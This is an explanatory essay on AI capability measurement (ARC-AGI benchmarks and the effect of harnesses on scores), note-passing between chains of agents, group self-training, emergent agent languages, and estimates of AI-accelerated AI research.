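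In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, can combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

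ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game works, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The foundation says humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. This doesn't show that a typical person could complete them all.

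The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is roughly

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels count for more. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives 7.8% as the official record before Claude Opus 5, though it also mentions scores of around 20% for another group of Anthropic models. These are the best results with ARC Prize's standard test software:

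| Model | Score reported in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At launch | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

Squaring makes progress look steeper than it is. A model that went from using four times as many actions as people to twice as many would raise its score from 6% to 25% without finishing any more levels. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly binary pattern, in which the best models generally play a game about as efficiently as people do once they understand it. So most of the rise probably came from models understanding more of the games.

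### Are these human-like concepts?

The games give some evidence of abstract thought. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player has to reuse what it has learned. The private games, which determine the official score, differ by design from the public ones. Astra took notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which to extend or shorten next. These notes resemble the short symbolic programs that Dehaene and colleagues think people use to represent shapes. With more helpful test software, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

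However, Astra probably learned to write such notes from human algebra and computer code, so the notes don't show that it could have developed symbolic notation by itself. Astra was also much less cost-efficient than people. If its bill covered one attempt at each of the 55 games, it cost about $315 per attempt, while ARC Prize paid people about $13.

Models may also do well on these tests because they were trained on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on the earlier puzzles, the model used the correct colour for each number, although the instructions never mentioned ARC or its colour code. The foundation believes that developers, intentionally or not, had trained the best models on large amounts of similar material. A model trained on millions of computer-generated puzzles may have little new to work out in the test. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 make such preparation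 harder, but developers could still train a model on many invented games.

A correct answer doesn't show how the solver found it, as with the baboons that seemed to understand "same" and "different". Changing the surface features rules out some shortcuts, and ARC-AGI-3 does this fairly well. But it doesn't test whether a concept learned in a game helps in a subject such as chemistry. Its games also have fixed rules and a definite end, which is one reason ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

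In March 2026 the foundation went further, arguing that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on knowledge of the subject. But human reasoning seems to depend on it too. Franklin's sailors could reason as well as the Netsilik, but they starved because they knew too little about the Arctic.

### Weights, context and notes

A language model can keep information in three places. Its weights hold what it learned in training, and developers normally don't change them after release. Its context is the text it can take into account at one time, such as the current conversation. Notes are files outside the model, which affect it only when it reads them back into its context. If a conversation grows too long for the context, software can replace the older parts with a summary, which is called compaction.

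A model that works out how to play a game usually stores what it learned only in its context, which lasts no longer than the conversation, while a person retains some of it in their brain. Continual learning therefore requires either weights that keep changing or notes good enough to substitute for those changes.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same set of ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and carries out its moves. With the standard harness, which produced the lower score, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The higher score came with the Provider Adapter, a harness that used OpenAI's own tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compact long conversations.

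| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both from the standard harness.

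Astra could evidently work out nearly all of these games if it didn't lose track of its own reasoning. The designers expected the games to require memory, among other abilities, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so the lower score reflects a real weakness. The case also resembles Baherwani and colleagues' experiment, in which giving a model the attention patterns it was missing produced most of a leap in performance that otherwise came later.

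This result is weak evidence for a general threshold, though, because the adapter changed two things at once and all the games share one format. Gains from a harness can also be very narrow. With a harness that researchers built around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Decoder reports that Chollet rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The adapter's benefits are therefore more likely than that harness's to carry over to other long tasks, but we can't tell how much from these games.

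### A profile with a zero in it

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure how close AI comes to the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. Their scale gives equal weight to ten broad abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for vision and 3 out of 10 for speed. Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

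The total of 57% is based on the assumption that the abilities add up. If they multiplied, or if the weakest set the limit, both models would score zero overall. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a total can hide a serious gap, and say that a system with 90% and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. GPT-5 was useful despite scoring zero on one ability, so neither of the stricter rules can be right for most work. People and software made up for the missing ability by giving the model the information it needed each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions".

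The 57% is out of date, because GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and later models are much better at puzzles like ARC's. The zero for memory is harder to raise by making models larger, because fixed weights store nothing new, however many there are. Workarounds can improve a great deal in the meantime, as Astra's second score suggests. Whether they can replace lasting memory depends partly on how well an agent can write down what it has learned.

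### Passing on what one agent learned

A language model starts with a large stock of human knowledge, so its skill at programming or medicine is no evidence that AI systems could build up such a stock themselves. To test that, researchers need to give the systems something to discover that isn't in their training data.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) created 56 small text worlds with hidden rules and made-up names. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Each attempt, or "life", starts from a different arrangement, so a memorised series of moves is almost useless but a rule still helps. A single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. Liu compared it with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and inherited a note of at most 300 characters,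 enough to state all the rules.

All six models did worse in the chain than alone. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives, and the other two improved even more slowly in the chain. GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.57 points out of 5 over the last four lives when it worked alone and 4.12 in the chain. It scored 2.21 with no information and 4.99 when Liu gave it the rules. So current models can learn a good deal within their context and pass on most of it, but some is lost.

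Liu then changed what the agents could read. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where it lost most:

| Arrangement | Average score, lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| New agent each life, with a note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| New agent each life, with an equally short note based on the full record | 3.47 |
| New agent each life, with the full record itself | 4.29 |
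| Same agent throughout | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent made no real difference. Most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries. Some rules take several lives to work out, but each agent left out observations that meant nothing to it, so later agents could not combine them with their own. Asking for more careful notes hardly helped, but allowing notes five times as long raised the score to 3.83.

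We can compare this with transmission fidelity in humans. When a GPT-6.1 Sol note stated a fact correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases. At that rate, a fact would last about nine links on average, according to the earlier formula for a chain of learners. When a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time.

Cumulative culture also has to go beyond what an individual could invent, but in Liu's worlds one agent with as many lives as the whole chain did better than the chain. Liu contrasts this with an experiment in which chains of eight people, who left messages about unfamiliar video games, learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The tasks differed, so we can't conclude that people would do better in Liu's worlds. The worlds are also small, and Liu does not claim that losses of this size would occur in real work.

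### Groups that build on their own work

Agents can also pass on discoveries by changing their weights. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), four small models wrote solutions to mathematical problems and checked one another's answers. A solution entered a shared collection only if every other model accepted it, and the models then trained on the collection. After repeated rounds, their average scores on four tests were 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points higher than at the start.

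The full system averaged 54.8%. Removing one part at a time lowered the average to 49.6% without the shared collection, 45.5% without changes to the weights, and 37.8% without checking. The original models averaged 41.5%, so the group did worse after training with unchecked solutions than if it had never trained. Accurate copying is evidently harmful when models copy mistakes.

Much of the improvement didn't depend on having a group, since the best method for training each model alone came within 2.9 to 6.5 points of the group's result. The models had also learned mathematics from human text, so the training may have helped them use what they already knew. The experiment shows that shared work can produce lasting gains stored in a model's weights, but mathematics is unusually easy to check, so the result may not extend to other subjects.

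*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a shared language and teach it to newcomers. One agent could see a fictional alien's symptoms, and another had the instructions for treating it. When every character they sent used up time and they could discuss their performance between rounds, the stronger models developed a shorthand that people couldn't understand, and could combine its parts to form new messages. Weaker models didn't invent such a language but could learn an existing one by watching others use it.

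This is better evidence of new shared knowledge than a high score on a school exam, because the agents agreed on the language during the experiment. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues say it shows potential for cumulative culture. A newcomer that learns the language preserves an improvement, as the ratchet requires. For culture to accumulate, later newcomers would also have to keep improving the language, or use it to discover things its inventors could not.

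A more open-ended simulation gives mixed results. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents with short lives looked for food on a grid, had offspring and left written records that outlasted them. Populations that could read these records survived for an average of 1,671 time steps and produced 5.3 records per agent. Populations that could write records but not read them survived longer, for 2,251 steps, but produced only 3.3 records per agent. Reading one another's records seems to have encouraged agents to write more without helping them survive. Giving agents a longer history to read also made populations die out sooner. *TerraLingua* suggests that the extra information overloaded the agents, which is plausible because they ran on a fairly small model.

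*TerraLingua* describes branching families of records in which later records built on earlier ones, as we would expect from cumulative culture. But another AI system traced most of this ancestry, and a long line of descent doesn't show that the later records were more useful.

Changes in AI agents' behaviour over generations may come from the underlying model's tendencies rather than from selection or learning. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another. The most successful half survived each round and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. The design couldn't rule out that each model tended to drift towards certain strategies whenever it wrote new ones. A control group without selection would help separate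 the two explanations.

### AI research on AI

A loop of AI improving AI could cross a threshold even if groups of agents never develop their own culture. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so we should treat the figure cautiously.

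The share of work that AI leads is also different from how much faster the research goes. Suppose that AI does a share *a* of the work instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − *a*)

This is 1.35 when *a* is 26%, 2 when it is 50% and 10 when it is 90%. Most of the benefit comes at high values of *a*, because the remaining human work limits the overall speed. The real effect of leading 26% of the work could be smaller than 1.35, since AI takes some time and people have to check the results. It could be larger if AI also helps with the other 74%.

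Faster research still doesn't guarantee a self-sustaining loop, because improvements may get harder to find. Suppose each generation of AI makes research 20% faster, but the next equally large improvement takes 30% more research. Each generation then takes about 8% longer than the last, even though AI speeds up research more and more. If each generation makes research 40% faster instead, each takes about 7% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. At 30%, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty. A small difference from that threshold in either direction would eventually have a large effect, as with neutrons in a reactor.

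Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Anthropic's figure is compatible with this, since its rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that the loop is getting stronger but does not show how close it is to the critical value. To find out, researchers would have to measure how long successive improvements of equal size take. They would also have to separate the contribution of AI from that of more staff and computing power, because higher spending alone could speed up a company's progress.

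### What has a counterpart in machines?

The number of parameters is a fairly clear counterpart to brain size, as the context is to working memory. Training on human text does some of what childhood does for people, by passing on what earlier generations learned. Copying works better in machines than in humans, because a developer can duplicate a model's weights exactly. Abstract thought has at least a partial counterpart, though we don't know how similar models' concepts are to human ones. A model whose weights stay fixed has no close equivalent to human long-term memory.

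AI systems don't face some of the obstacles that hominins faced. In Boyd and Richerson's model, accurate copying could evolve only if it benefited the first animals that could do it, but AI developers can fund an ability long before it becomes useful. AI agents also don't need an urge to share information, because a developer can instruct them to write notes for one another.

Population size is the most misleading comparison. In Henrich's equation, a large group makes progress because its members' attempts vary and someone occasionally does better than the expert. A company can run a very large number of copies of a model, but the copies vary only through chance and what they have read since training, so they may tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, a skill with *α*/*β* = 7 needed about 616 learners. If learners' results varied half as much, it would need about 675,000.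 Zhuang's experiment fits this, since a mixed group of models improved faster and ended up better than more uniform groups.
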